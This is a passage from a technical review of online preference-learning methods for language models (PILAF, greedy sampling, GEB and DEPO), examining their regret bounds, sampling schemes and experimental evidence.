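The iterative experiments also depart from the theory in a way the table omits. They generate all the pairs at the start of an iteration, then train on them for two epochs, or passes through the data. The gradients line up only for the policy that generated the pairs, so they line up less well as training changes the policy. The online experiments are closer to the theory because they generate new pairs for every batch.

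### PILAF's experiments

Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the preferred responses in HH-RLHF, a dataset of about 161,000 prompts on helpfulness and harmlessness, and used the result as π_ref. They used Skywork-Reward-8B, a reward model, to label the pairs and to score the final policies on about 8,550 test prompts. All methods started from the same policy, which had been trained with one iteration of on-policy DPO, and received one label per pair.

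The best-of-8 baseline used DPO's implicit reward to pick the best and worst of eight responses, and sent only those two to the labeller. This avoids the extra feedback in Dong and colleagues' version. The hybrid baseline was XPO with its (π_t, π_ref) sampler, which Xie and colleagues did not use in their own experiments. J is the reward minus 0.1 times the KL divergence.

| Sampler | Iterative: reward | KL | J | Online: reward | KL | J |
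| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (π_t, π_t) | −10.16 | 35.20 | −13.68 | −4.96 | 21.50 | −7.11 |
| Best-of-8 | −10.13 | 32.38 | −13.37 | −5.54 | 12.35 | −6.77 |
| (π_t, π_ref) with XPO's bonus | −10.51 | 22.86 | −12.80 | −6.42 | 16.46 | −8.07 |
| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.01 | −12.30 | −4.88 | 15.42 | −6.42 |

(The preprint prints −8.96 for XPO's J in the online setting, but the reward and KL divergence in the same row give −8.07.)

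PILAF has the highest J in both settings. In the online setting, its advantage over on-policy sampling comes almost entirely from a smaller KL penalty. The rewards differ by 0.08, while PILAF's KL divergence is 6 units lower. A third experiment started from a policy that had overfitted to a fixed dataset. PILAF finished with a J of −6.19, compared with −7.28 for best-of-8 and −7.93 for on-policy sampling. PILAF's final J was slightly higher from the overfitted policy than from the ordinary one, even though the overfitted policy was supposed to be a poor starting point.

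The comparison with on-policy sampling isolates the effect of the sampler, since both methods use the same loss, labels and starting policy, whereas the XPO baseline also changes the loss. The tables give one figure per method without error bars, so it is hard to tell how much of each margin is due to chance.

Feng and colleagues also report that PILAF reduces annotation and computing costs by over 40% in the iterative setting, because it reached the baselines' final reward about 40% earlier in training. The saving in labels is doubtful because the labeller had judged every pair before training began, and the model had already seen all of them once after 60% of the two-epoch run. To show a saving, they would need a run with 40% fewer labelled pairs. The saving in computation is more plausible, although generating a PILAF pair takes about 1.5 times as much computation as an ordinary pair,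 because drawing from π⁺ or π⁻ requires running two models.

The experiments do not measure the approximation error either. They track reward and KL divergence, but the theory concerns the angle between two gradients. Because the labeller is a reward model, the true reward is known, so one could estimate both gradients from samples and compare the angle between them under on-policy sampling, PILAF and a closer approximation to T-PILAF. Without that measurement, one cannot rule out a simpler cause for the gains, such as the greater variety from pairing two slightly different policies. Testing π⁺ and π⁻ in other proportions, or with a mixing strength different from β, would help separate these explanations.

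Feng and colleagues left Shi, Zhou and Du's sampler out of their comparisons with PILAF because, they said, it has many more hyperparameters to tune.

### Later work on choosing pairs

Shi, Song and colleagues construct a problem in which the policy class does not contain the best policy. A two-stage method with a separate reward model finds the best available policy, while online DPO with the exact T-PILAF sampler does not. This is consistent with the alignment theorem, whose error term vanishes only if the policy can fit the rewards. The theorem also assumes the Bradley–Terry model. For general preferences, *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* shows that DPO has a unique solution for a given sampler, but the condition that defines this solution involves the sampling distribution. Changing the sampler can therefore change the solution as well as the speed of convergence.

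An appendix to *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) applies the slope correction through the learning rate instead of the sampler. It analyses updates on one sampled pair at a time and increases the learning rate where the sigmoid is flat. This can even out the gradient without collecting more labels on lopsided pairs, but larger steps also magnify the noise in each label.

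*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) addresses the first round, where PILAF has no effect. The method generates a large pool of responses from π_ref and chooses in advance which pairs to label. The paper proves matching upper and lower bounds on the final policy's shortfall. Both depend on the chosen pairs through a single matrix, which measures how well the labels determine the parameters that matter for J. This analysis addresses the labelling budget more directly than gradient alignment does. In tests on IMDb film reviews and Anthropic's HH data, the paper's designs needed fewer labels than common selection rules.

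*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) reports a less encouraging result. In online DPO, selecting pairs by uncertainty gave a negligible improvement in win rate over random selection on harmlessness, helpfulness and instruction following. The proposed explanation is that a modern model's own responses already form a rich pool. The study did not test PILAF, but given its result, any derived sampler should have to beat random on-policy pairs over several seeds.

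## Greedy sampling: proofs for simpler data collection

PILAF and the mixed sampler of Shi, Zhou and Du start from theory, but their language-model implementations keep only part of it. Another way to close the gap between theory and practice is to prove a guarantee for a method that is already simple. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, published by Di Wu, Chengshuai Shi and two colleagues in October 2025, does this for a learner that acts on its current estimate, with no bonus and no uncertainty calculation. As noted earlier, the regret bound is logarithmic in the number of rounds but exponential in 1/β, and at β = 0.1 its leading constant is in the tens of billions.

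### The algorithm and its bounds

In bandit theory, a greedy learner always picks the option with the highest estimate. The learner here is greedy in a milder sense, because the KL penalty keeps its policy random. Each round has three steps:

1. Draw a prompt, one response from π_t and one from π_ref, and ask the labeller to compare them.
2. Fit a reward function r̂ to all the comparisons so far by maximum likelihood.
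3. Take the best policy for that reward function, π_ref exp(r̂/β)/Z, as π_{t+1}.

With DPO's implicit reward, a single DPO fit replaces the last two steps. This gives the algorithm in XPO's theorem with the bonus strength set to zero.

The theorem assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that one of N candidate reward functions is the true one. With probability at least 1 − δ,

Regret(T) ≤ (4/β) exp(2/β + 1) · d log(NT/δ),

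where d is the eluder dimension, a measure of how often a new pair can still surprise a learner that fits all the earlier ones. For linear rewards, d itself grows like log T.

A second version drops the Bradley–Terry model. The learner estimates the probability that each response beats each other response, and its next policy is the Nash policy for those estimates. This policy weights each response by π_ref exp(P/β), where P is the response's chance of beating the Nash policy itself. Since the policy appears on both sides of the equation, the learner has to solve for it by repeated substitution, which is practical only for a short list of responses. Regret now measures how far each policy falls below the Nash value against its strongest opponent. The bound has the same form, with a leading factor of

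(4/β) exp(3/β) [1 + (4/β²) exp(6/β)].

For this setting, the earlier theorem of Ye and colleagues, which needed an uncertainty-seeking second policy, implied a regret that grows like √T.

### How the KL penalty replaces optimism

An ordinary greedy learner can fail because of one unlucky label. If the estimate for the best option drops below the estimate for another, the learner stops choosing the best option and never discovers the mistake. The KL penalty prevents this. Every candidate policy has the form π_ref exp(r/β)/Z with r between 0 and 1, so exp(r/β) and Z both lie between 1 and exp(1/β). Therefore

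exp(−1/β) ≤ π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ≤ exp(1/β).

Suppose π_ref generates three responses equally often, and a bad estimate gives the best one a reward of 0 and the other two a reward of 1. The next policy still generates the best response 16% of the time at β = 1, but only about once in 44,000 attempts at β = 0.1.

The penalty also explains why the regret is logarithmic. The derivation of the exact solution implies that the shortfall of π_t equals β KL(π_t ‖ π⋆). Because both policies are tilted versions of π_ref, the shortfall is about 1/(2β) times the variance of the error in the estimated rewards when that error is small. The shortfall therefore scales with the square of the error. If the error shrinks like 1/√t, the shortfall shrinks like 1/t, and its sum over T rounds grows like log T.

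For larger errors, the shortfall is at most (1/β) E[error²], but the average is over responses from another policy, π′, which is the best policy for some blend of the true and estimated rewards. π′ can't be computed, and none of the training data came from it. An optimistic learner adds a bonus so that its estimates are never too low, which allows π_t to replace π′ in the bound. Greedy sampling leaves out the bonus, so its proof uses the likelihood ratio instead. Both policies are within a factor of exp(1/β) of π_ref, so π′ is at most exp(2/β) times as likely as π_t to generate any response. Replacing π′ with π_t therefore multiplies the bound by at most exp(2/β).

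| Quantity | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Range of π/π_ref | 0.37 to 2.7 | 1/22,000 to 22,000 |
| Factor as the theorems state it, exp(1/β) | 2.7 | 22,000 |
| Constant in the Bradley–Terry proof | 80 | 53 billion |
| Constant in the general-preference proof | 130,000 | 2 × 10⁴³ |

The theorems in the main text give the factor as exp(1/β), but the proofs in the appendix give much larger factors: exp(2/β) for Bradley–Terry preferences and exp(9/β) for general ones. (One step of the Bradley–Terry proof also omits a square, and restoring it would make that constant about five times larger.) With d = 10, N = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the Bradley–Terry bound guarantees an average shortfall of at most 0.1 after about 180,000 comparisons at β = 1, and after about 230 trillion at β = 0.1. If the reward range is wider than 1, R_max/β replaces 1/β, so a large β does not help when rewards vary widely.

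### Reconciling the theorem with XPO's counterexample

The result is consistent with the two-response example of Xie and colleagues, even though passive exploration stays stuck there for exponentially many rounds. The greedy theorem applies to that example because π_t stays equal to π_ref, and the greedy learner gets stuck as well. At β = 0.02 it is stuck for about 260 rounds, but the constant in the regret bound is about 10⁴⁶, so the regret from those rounds is far below the bound.

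Wu, Shi and colleagues leave open whether the exponential factor is necessary, but the two-response example largely settles this. If the rewards are changed to 1 and 0, and π_ref generates the better response with probability exp(−0.9/β), the same argument as before shows that the greedy learner can build up regret of roughly 0.05 exp(0.9/β) before it sees that response. A better proof might reduce the exponent from 2/β to about 1/β, but it could not make the factor polynomial.

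Optimism avoids the exponential factor. In their later work on other penalties, Wu, Shi and colleagues prove a bound for an optimistic learner under the same assumptions about rewards and labels. For the KL penalty, the bound's constant is about 43/β, or 43 at β = 1 and 435 at β = 0.1. The bonus therefore tightens the guarantee by at most a factor of two at β = 1 and by a factor of about 100 million at β = 0.1. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) finds the same linear dependence on 1/β for a learner that observes rewards directly, and proves that no algorithm can improve on linear dependence in that regime.

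*When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about when each method is preferable. Under a strong penalty, the reference policy's randomness provides the exploration, and greedy sampling has a regret bound that doesn't depend on the eluder dimension. As the penalty weakens, the policy concentrates on fewer responses, and deliberate exploration has the better guarantee. Language-model training usually falls in the weak-penalty regime, with β at 0.1 or below and rewards that differ by several units.

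### A guarantee that does not require updating the sampler

The bounded ratio has an awkward consequence. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* also contains an offline theorem, in which the learner fits a reward function once to a fixed dataset. If both responses in every pair come from π_ref, the number of comparisons that guarantees a shortfall of at most ε is

(6/β) exp(2/β + 1) log(N/δ)/ε.

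This bound has the same exponential as the online bound, but without the eluder dimension. Every candidate policy is close to π_ref as measured by the ratio, so data from π_ref are good enough for all of them. Together, the two theorems show that greedy sampling works eventually, but not that it works better than collecting all the data at the start, so they give no reason to update the sampling policy during training.

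The on-policy result of Kim and colleagues, described earlier, does separate the two. It also matches common practice more closely than most theorems in this area, since each DPO fit uses only the newest batch and the reference policy stays fixed. In a chat experiment, they trained Llama 3 8B Instruct this way for three rounds, using a reward model to label the data. The trained model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 32.0% to 45.4%, while offline DPO reached 41.3% after three passes through its data. In a summarisation experiment with a 1.4-billion-parameter model, on-policy DPO kept improving over five rounds, while offline DPO levelled off after its first pass. However, the on-policy model received new labels in every round and the offline model had only those from the first, so the comparison does not separate the effect of better sampling from that of more feedback.

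Kim and colleagues also prove that a hybrid scheme removes the dependence on coverage and needs only two rounds. The scheme draws half the data from π_t and half from a fixed distribution over prompts and responses, which the learner computes in advance so that the data measure every direction in feature space adequately. Computing that distribution requires solving an optimisation problem over all possible responses for every prompt, and the language-model experiments do not include it.

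### The second response

The greedy theorem, like XPO's, takes its second response from π_ref, so as stated it does not cover the (π_t, π_t) scheme that most training pipelines use. The greedy proof is easy to extend, though. Comparisons determine rewards only up to an additive constant, so the proof can measure every error relative to the average error over π_ref's responses. It uses π_ref's average because the second responses come from π_ref. If they come from π_t, the proof can use π_t's average, and the remaining steps hold with the same constant. This argument works for any second sampler under the Bradley–Terry model. With general preferences, moving to (π_t, π_t) raises the largest exponent from 9/β to 10/β.

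XPO's proof lacks this flexibility because it relies on a fixed second sampler to avoid exponential factors in 1/β. The greedy proof's bound already includes a factor of exp(2/β) for the worst possible mismatch between policies, which also covers a change of sampler. With the extension, the theorem would formally cover the method used in practice, but at β = 0.1 the guarantee would still require hundreds of trillions of comparisons.

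### Simulations with six responses

Wu, Shi and colleagues tested the algorithm on a synthetic problem with six possible responses. They represented each prompt and each response by five random numbers between 0 and 1, and used a random 5 × 5 matrix to compute the reward from them. As printed, the formula gives rewards that average about 3, so the description may omit a rescaling step. For general preferences, they replaced the matrix with a table of 125 numbers. They set β to 1 and averaged five runs.

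Under the Bradley–Terry model, the experiments compared greedy sampling with an optimistic learner that added an uncertainty bonus, at strengths of 0.3 and 0.5, and also drew its second response from π_ref. Under general preferences, the enhancer of Ye and colleagues required too much computation even for this small problem, so the second response was instead the winner of a tournament among one or three responses from π_t. All the methods converged at similar rates, and greedy sampling ended with slightly more regret than the optimistic versions. Further runs at β = 1/2 and β = 1/3 also converged.

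With only one entrant, the tournament makes no selection, so the second response is an ordinary draw from π_t. This is the (π_t, π_t) scheme without a bonus, although Wu, Shi and colleagues describe it as a weak form of optimism. The experiment is therefore an unintended comparison of the two common samplers, and it shows little difference between them.

These settings are too easy to show what is lost by leaving out optimism. If π_ref is uniform and rewards lie between 0 and 1, every candidate policy gives each of the six responses a probability of at least about 7% at β = 1, and at least about 1% at β = 1/3. An optimism bonus adds little when every response is sampled regularly. Running the same code at β = 0.05, with a reference policy that rarely generates the best response, would have been a harder test. Wu, Shi and colleagues themselves call for larger experiments.

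### Penalties other than KL

*f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, from May 2026, extends the analysis to a family of penalties. An f-divergence is the average of f(π/π_ref) over responses from π_ref, where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(u) = u log u gives the KL penalty. The best policy is then

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · h((r(x,y) − λ)/β),

where h is the inverse of the derivative f′ and λ makes the probabilities sum to one. Wu, Shi and colleagues consider only penalties that keep every probability above zero, which rules out total variation and the plain chi-squared divergence. The best policy therefore remains random, as it does under KL. They prove guarantees for two sampling designs, neither of which is greedy.

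The first is optimistic. Like Li and Yan's algorithm, it compares π_t with π_{t−1} and matches the bonus to those comparisons, but it adds the uncertainty directly to each estimated reward instead of changing the fitting step. Its regret is at most a constant times (C/β) d log(NT/δ), where C depends on the penalty and equals 1 for KL.

The second design avoids the uncertainty calculation. An error in the estimated reward matters most where it changes the policy most, and the derivative h′ measures how much the policy changes. The main sampler, π′, is therefore proportional to π_ref h′. For example, if π_ref generates two responses equally often, the penalty adds (u − 1)² to the KL function, and the current policy generates the responses 95% and 5% of the time, then π′ generates them 83% and 17% of the time. The full scheme also mixes in tilted pairs, as T-PILAF does. For the KL penalty, h′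 equals h, so π′ is the current policy and the scheme is exactly T-PILAF.

Its guarantee has the same form and limits as T-PILAF's. It applies only once T is very large and the estimate is already close to the truth. It does not bound how long the estimate takes to get that close, which is the period when exploration matters.

Wu, Shi and colleagues tested both designs on a similar synthetic problem with ten responses and 25 unknown parameters, again over five runs. The derivative-based sampler did best, and greedy sampling was competitive with both designs. The optimistic learner in the simulation differed slightly from the one in the theorem. Its second response came from π_{t−1}, but its bonus measured uncertainty relative to π_ref's responses. The greedy paper used the same bonus formula, which suited its opponents from π_ref, so the formula may have carried over. The mismatch probably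 did little harm here because the rewards of all responses share the same 25 parameters, but the same kind of mismatch leaves VPO stuck in Li and Yan's first example.

They also report smaller shortfalls for two of the other penalties than for KL and take this as support for the theory, in which those penalties have smaller constants. But the comparison used different objectives. Near π_ref, and for the same β, the penalty with the extra (u − 1)² is three times as strong as KL. A stronger penalty keeps all the policies closer together, which shrinks the shortfall under any algorithm. Matching the strength of the penalties first would have made the test fairer.

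### Drawing from π_t in practice

Implementations sample from π_t only approximately. Developers often lower the temperature. At 0.9, the setting in the summarisation experiment of Kim and colleagues, a word with a 10% chance against a single alternative drops to 8%, and a response that depends on ten such words becomes about nine times rarer. Pipelines also generate large batches before training on them, so most gradient steps use responses from an earlier version of the policy. Separate programs usually handle generation and training, and as *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, differences in numerical precision and in the order of additions lead them to compute different probabilities from the same weights. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?*, measured this difference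 for a 7-billion-parameter model that learned from a teacher's scores on its own responses. The KL divergence between the two programs was 0.0008 per token, which adds up to 0.24 over 300 tokens and about 13 over 16,384, the longest response they allowed. Distillation still worked at more than 200 times the per-token difference, while two reinforcement-learning methods broke down at about 12 and 60 times. DPO may be fairly tolerant too, because its loss does not use the probability with which the sampler generated a response. A mismatch changes which pairs the labeller sees, but each label still reflects the difference between the two responses shown.

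## GEB and DEPO: redesigning the exploration bonus

Greedy sampling drops the exploration bonus, while two other papers keep it and change its formula. In *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, released in autumn 2025 and then published at ICLR 2026, Wendi Li, Changdae Oh and Sharon Li introduce GEB to replace bonuses that they say do not produce optimism. In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) propose DEPO, whose bonus depends on which comparisons the learner has already made. Neither closes the gap between theory and practice, because GEB's theorem does not bound the number of comparisons and DEPO's code makes almost no use of the uncertainty it calculates.

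### The argument that existing bonuses cancel out

Li, Oh and Li start from the basic form of the optimistic term, which is the highest value of J that any policy could reach if r were the true reward. Under the KL penalty, this is the average of β log Z(x). When they substitute DPO's implicit reward, Z(x) becomes 1, as in the derivation of SELM's bonus, so the basic bonus is β log 1 = 0 for every policy. They conclude that training with this bonus gives the same policies as plain DPO.

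The algebra is right, but the implicit reward is only one of many reward functions that lead to the same policy. These functions differ only by a constant, which also shifts the basic bonus, and substituting the implicit reward sets that constant to the value that makes the bonus zero. Cen and colleagues had already dealt with this problem by calibrating the rewards. With π_ref as the calibration policy, the bonus becomes β KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is zero only if the policy still equals π_ref. XPO and SELM derive the same term in other ways.

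A small example shows the difference. Suppose π_ref generates response *a* 1% of the time and *b* otherwise, β = 0.1, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. Every comparison so far has been between two copies of *b*, so the labels do not favour any of these estimates:

| Estimated rewards of *a* and *b* | How often the best policy generates *a* | Basic bonus | Bonus after the substitution | Bonus calibrated to π_ref |
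| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 and 0 | 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 99.6% | 0.540 | 0 | 0.530 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 in 2.2 million | 0.999 | 0 | 0.009 |
| 1 and 1 | 1% | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The basic bonus is highest when both rewards are 1, in which case the best policy is π_ref. So Li, Oh and Li are right that this bonus does not encourage exploration. But the calibrated bonus, which XPO and SELM use, favours the policy that tries *a*.

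The criticism by Li, Oh and Li therefore does not affect the older guarantees. The proof by Xie and colleagues uses the difference between the highest value of J and the average reward of π_ref's responses, and that difference does not cancel. In an appendix, Li, Oh and Li accept that the older losses work in practice "due to various adaptations and approximations". They also object that VPO's experiments used losing responses in place of a proper calibration policy. This objection is fair because VPO's theorem rules out that substitution.

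### Penalties other than KL

The diagnosis has more substance for other penalties. Li, Oh and Li study the α-divergences, a family of f-divergences with one parameter, written q here because α already stands for the bonus strength. The usual KL penalty has q = 1, the Hellinger distance has q = ½, and forward KL, which swaps the two policies, has q = 0. The same substitution turns the basic bonus into

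(β/q) E[(π/π_ref)^q − 1], with responses from π_ref.

For q between 0 and 1, this average is highest when π equals π_ref, so the bonus pulls the policy back towards the reference. As q approaches 0, it becomes −β KL(π_ref ‖ π), the calibrated KL bonus with its sign reversed. In the example, the policy that nearly always generates *a* scores −0.53 and π_ref scores 0.

Li, Oh and Li write that the older adaptations cannot extend beyond KL, but calibration can. Let u = π/π_ref. Subtracting the average reward of π_ref's responses from the basic bonus gives

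β E[(u − 1) f′(u) − f(u)], with responses from π_ref.

Because f is convex and f(1) = 0, this is never negative, and it is zero at π = π_ref. The calibrated bonus therefore rewards moving away from the reference under any of these penalties. The optimistic algorithm of Wu, Shi and colleagues also covers them.

Another theorem in the GEB paper extends the claimed collapse onto π_ref to every penalty for which x f″(x) is monotone. The proof shows that π_ref is a stationary point of the bonus, but not whether it is a maximum or a minimum. For the Pearson chi-squared penalty, f(x) = (x − 1)², one of the cases Li, Oh and Li name, π_ref is a minimum. In the example, π_ref scores 0 and the policy that favours *a* scores 9.8.

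### The corrected bonus and its condition

GEB replaces the ratio π/π_ref in the formula with another function of the policy, u:

(β/q) E[u^q − 1], with responses from π_ref.

For the KL penalty this is simply β times the average of u − 1. The theorem requires u to be greater than q and puts a condition on its derivatives, which ensures that

∂² bonus / ∂π(y|x) ∂π_ref(y|x) ≤ 0.

For a given current probability, the bonus should push a response's probability up more strongly (or down less strongly) if the response is rare under π_ref. The underlying definition of optimism refers to all the policies that have generated data so far, but the theorem replaces these policies with π_ref. A response that is rare under π_ref therefore counts as unexplored even if the labeller has already judged it many times.

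If u depends on π alone, any decreasing function satisfies the condition. Li, Oh and Li test 1 + q − π, 1/π and arctanh(1 − π) + q. XPO's bonus, with u = 1 − log π, also satisfies the condition. Li, Oh and Li fit the bonuses of SELM, VPO and SE-POPO into the same framework.

The theorem establishes the sign of this derivative and nothing more. It contains no regret bound, and the sampling scheme for the comparisons plays no part in it. Nor is the condition enough to produce exploration, as the two-response example shows. These are the bonuses under the KL penalty, without the factor β and additive constants:

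| Bonus, averaged over π_ref's responses | π_ref | Policy that nearly always generates *a* | Policy that almost never generates *a* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −log π (XPO) | 0.056 | 5.4 | 0.15 |
| −π | −0.98 | −0.01 | −0.99 |
| 1/π | 2.0 | 221 | 21,800 |
| arctanh(1 − π) | 0.036 | 3.0 | 0.076 |

The choice u = 1/π scores the policy that abandons the rare response far above any other. This choice satisfies the condition because the condition varies π_ref while holding π fixed. At the start of training, however, π equals π_ref, so the same responses are rare under both, and the bonus pushes *a* down about 100 times as hard as *b*.

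The linear choice does better because it favours *a* and its expected gradient at the start of training is generally not zero, unlike that of XPO's bonus. But it works poorly for long texts. If π gives each of 300 tokens a probability of 37%, the whole response has a probability of about 10⁻¹³⁰, so −π has practically no gradient and 1/π is extremely large. At such small probabilities, arctanh(1 − π) is almost exactly a constant minus ½ log π, which makes it XPO's bonus at half strength. A practical implementation of −π or 1/π needs some rescaling, such as an average over tokens, which the theorem's formulas do not include.

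### GEB's experiments

Li, Oh and Li trained Dong and colleagues' supervised Llama 3 8B and Mistral's 7B Instruct model for three rounds, using a reward model to label the responses. The online loop they describe samples both responses from π_t and keeps all earlier comparisons. In the pseudocode for the experiments, both responses come from π_ref, training uses only the current pairs, and replacing π_ref with the newly trained policy is optional. With the replacement, this is the (π_t, π_t) scheme with a moving reference policy. Without it, every response would come from the initial model, so the training would effectively not be online.

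The code also computes the bonus only on losing responses. Li, Oh and Li justify this by arguing that losing responses lie in low-probability regions. If that were true, the bonus would lower the probability of the same responses it is supposed to promote. The restriction raised the win rate in all nine settings they compared, by 0.07 to 2.58 points. That is a good reason to use it, but, as with VPO, the gain may not come from exploration.

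For the main experiments they chose the best of five bonus strengths between 10⁻⁸ and 1. They ran the comparison with DPO five times. The table shows win rates against the starting model under the KL penalty, with standard deviations:

| Method | Mistral | Llama |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Iterative DPO | 77.5 ± 1.3 | 72.9 ± 0.9 |
| GEB, 1 + q − π | 80.6 ± 1.0 | 73.9 ± 1.1 |
| GEB, 1/π | 79.7 ± 1.1 | 74.4 ± 0.9 |
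| GEB, arctanh | 79.6 ± 1.0 | 74.6 ± 1.0 |

Across both models and three penalties, 13 of the 18 differences from DPO have a p-value below 0.05. This is stronger evidence that a GEB term helps than there is for the bonuses in XPO and SE-POPO, which were tested with single runs.

Whether GEB beats the older bonuses is less clear, because the repeated runs don't include them. In the single-run results, the best GEB variant leads the best of XPO, VPO and SELM by 1.3 points on Mistral and 0.8 on Llama. If one run has a standard deviation of about one point, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, which is larger than either lead. On AlpacaEval 2.0 with Llama, the three GEB variants scored 28.3, 26.1 and 24.9, compared with 25.7 for DPO.

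One of Li, Oh and Li's baselines tests the diagnosis by training models with the uncalibrated bonus under the Hellinger and forward KL penalties. The bonus lowered the win rate in three of four cases, by 1.2 to 3.6 points, and raised it by 0.6 points in the fourth. This fits the predicted pull towards π_ref.

Two other tests used settings where good responses are rare. The first was a bandit with 1,000 options, in which π_ref seldom picks the best one. DPO settled on an inferior option, while all three GEB variants found the best. The second test trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,000 mathematics problems, after removing those the model could solve within two attempts. The share of problems solved in at least one of 16 attempts, averaged over three benchmarks, was 56.9% for DPO and between 61.9% and 62.8% for GEB. Settings with rare good responses are the right ones for testing exploration, but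 DPO was the only baseline in both tests, and XPO's bonus might have done as well as GEB's.

### DEPO: uncertainty from past comparisons

Zhang, Tang and colleagues object instead that many bonuses are averages over the current policy's responses, which a learner cannot estimate reliably from old comparisons with limited coverage. A few unlucky labels can make a kind of response look bad. The policy then stops generating it, so no new labels arrive to correct the mistake.

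This complaint fits SE-POPO's full bonus well, since Chen and colleagues had to drop the term involving the policy's own responses. It fits XPO, VPO and SELM less well, because their derivations average over responses from a fixed policy, and generating those responses requires no labels. With exact optimisation, the labels also limit these bonuses. The complaint is stronger for partly trained networks, where the labels are not guaranteed to do this.

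DEPO adds an explicit measure of uncertainty to SE-POPO's bonus on win probability:

E[σ( r_π(x,y) − r_π(x,y′) + b_t(x,y,y′) )], with y from π and y′ from the sampler,

where r_π = β log(π/π_ref) is the implicit reward. The radius b_t is an upper limit on the error in the estimated reward difference:

b_t(x,y,y′) = c_t √(ψᵀ V_t⁻¹ ψ), with ψ = φ(x,y) − φ(x,y′).

The matrix V_t records the covered directions, as it did for Xiong and colleagues' uncertainty-seeking policy. Xiong and colleagues had no fixed features φ for a neural network. Zhang, Tang and colleagues take them from the initial model, whose weights stay frozen. They average its last-layer activations over the tokens of a response, reduce the result to 512 numbers with a fixed random projection, and subtract the mean over the responses to the same prompt. After each comparison, they update V_t⁻¹ with a standard formula instead of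 inverting the matrix from scratch.

### The diversity theorem

The theorem bounds preference regret, the shortfall in win probability against the sampler. It assumes the Bradley–Terry model, a finite class of reward functions, and rewards that are linear in d known features with weights of length at most S. Up to logarithms, the regret is at most

√T log(|R|/δ) + e^(O(S)) d√T.

DEPO's bound has an exponential dependence on reward size that SE-POPO's bound on preference regret avoids. This dependence appears because DEPO measures uncertainty in reward, so its proof has to divide by the slope of the sigmoid. However, DEPO's linear rewards are easier to reconcile with the Bradley–Terry model than SE-POPO's linear preferences.

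Zhang, Tang and colleagues present a second bound as their main improvement. Suppose the expected square of ψ's component along every direction is at least γ in every round. The last term then becomes

e^(O(S)) √d ( √(T/γ) + 1/γ² ),

which they say can be tighter. It can't be, except by logarithmic factors. The theorem assumes that ψ has length at most 1, so its squared components along d perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, and γ is at most 1/d. Then √d · √(T/γ) is at least d√T, the term it was meant to improve. With 512 features, 1/γ² is also at least 262,144.

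Even the first bound is of little use for a realistic run. With d = 512 and the exponential factor set to 1, d√T falls below a tenth of T only after about 26 million rounds. The proof also has a gap, because it treats the policy's implicit reward as the maximum-likelihood estimate. The policy maximises likelihood plus a bonus, so its implicit reward will generally differ from that estimate.

### From the formula to the code

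| Part | Theorem | Experiments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Second response | From a sampler fixed before each round; the algorithm refreshes it every H rounds | From the current policy |
| Rounds | T | Three |
| First response in the bonus | From the policy being trained | Its implicit reward drops out |
| Pairs that receive a radius | New pairs | Pairs the labeller has already judged |
| Scale of the radius | Set by a formula, so the radius shrinks as data accumulate | Reset so that the median stays near 0.02 |

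The third and fourth changes remove the exploration. In the full formula, a policy can raise its bonus by generating responses with a large radius. The code instead computes the radius for stored pairs from frozen features, so the radius does not depend on the policy and only shifts the sigmoid's input.

The shift has very little effect. At the start of training, the slope of the sigmoid determines how strongly the bonus acts on a stored response. A radius of 0.02 lowers that slope from 0.25 to 0.249975. For a pair ten times as uncertain, the slope falls to 0.2475, so the bonus is very slightly weaker on the more uncertain pair. Later in training, the effect on a median pair is still at most about 2%. Otherwise, the objective is SE-POPO's shortened one, assuming a sign in the paper is a misprint. As printed, the bonus raises the probability of the sampler's response, whereas SE-POPO's bonus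 lowers it.

The features could still help choose which pairs to label. A program could draw eight responses from π_t and send the labeller the pair with the largest radius, which would be much closer to what Xiong and colleagues analysed. It is uncertain whether this would beat random pairs, given the negligible gain from uncertainty-based selection in *Random Is Hard to Beat*.

### DEPO's results

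The experiments follow SE-POPO's setup, with Llama 3 8B, the same prompts and labeller, and the (π_t, π_t) scheme for every method. The scores after three rounds are:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Win rate, held-out training prompts | Win rate, AlpacaEval prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iterative DPO | 36.14 ± 0.57 | 72.5 ± 0.66 | 91.2 ± 0.47 |
| XPO | 38.23 ± 0.68 | 72.9 ± 0.57 | 91.6 ± 0.35 |
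| SE-POPO's bonus | 40.13 ± 0.71 | 73.2 ± 0.54 | 92.4 ± 0.67 |
| DEPO | 41.56 ± 0.60 | 74.1 ± 0.53 | 92.8 ± 0.39 |

Zhang, Tang and colleagues do not define the spreads. The three baseline scores in the first column are within 0.04 points of those Chen and colleagues published earlier. New runs with spreads of 0.6 or 0.7 would rarely agree so closely, so these baselines may not be independent of the earlier table.

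DEPO scores 1.4, 0.9 and 0.4 points higher than SE-POPO's bonus. The two objectives are nearly the same, so the radius probably did not cause this lead. Cutting the bonus strength to a tenth should bring DEPO close to plain DPO, but its average reward on held-out prompts fell to −3.89, well below DPO's −2.36, which is also hard to explain.

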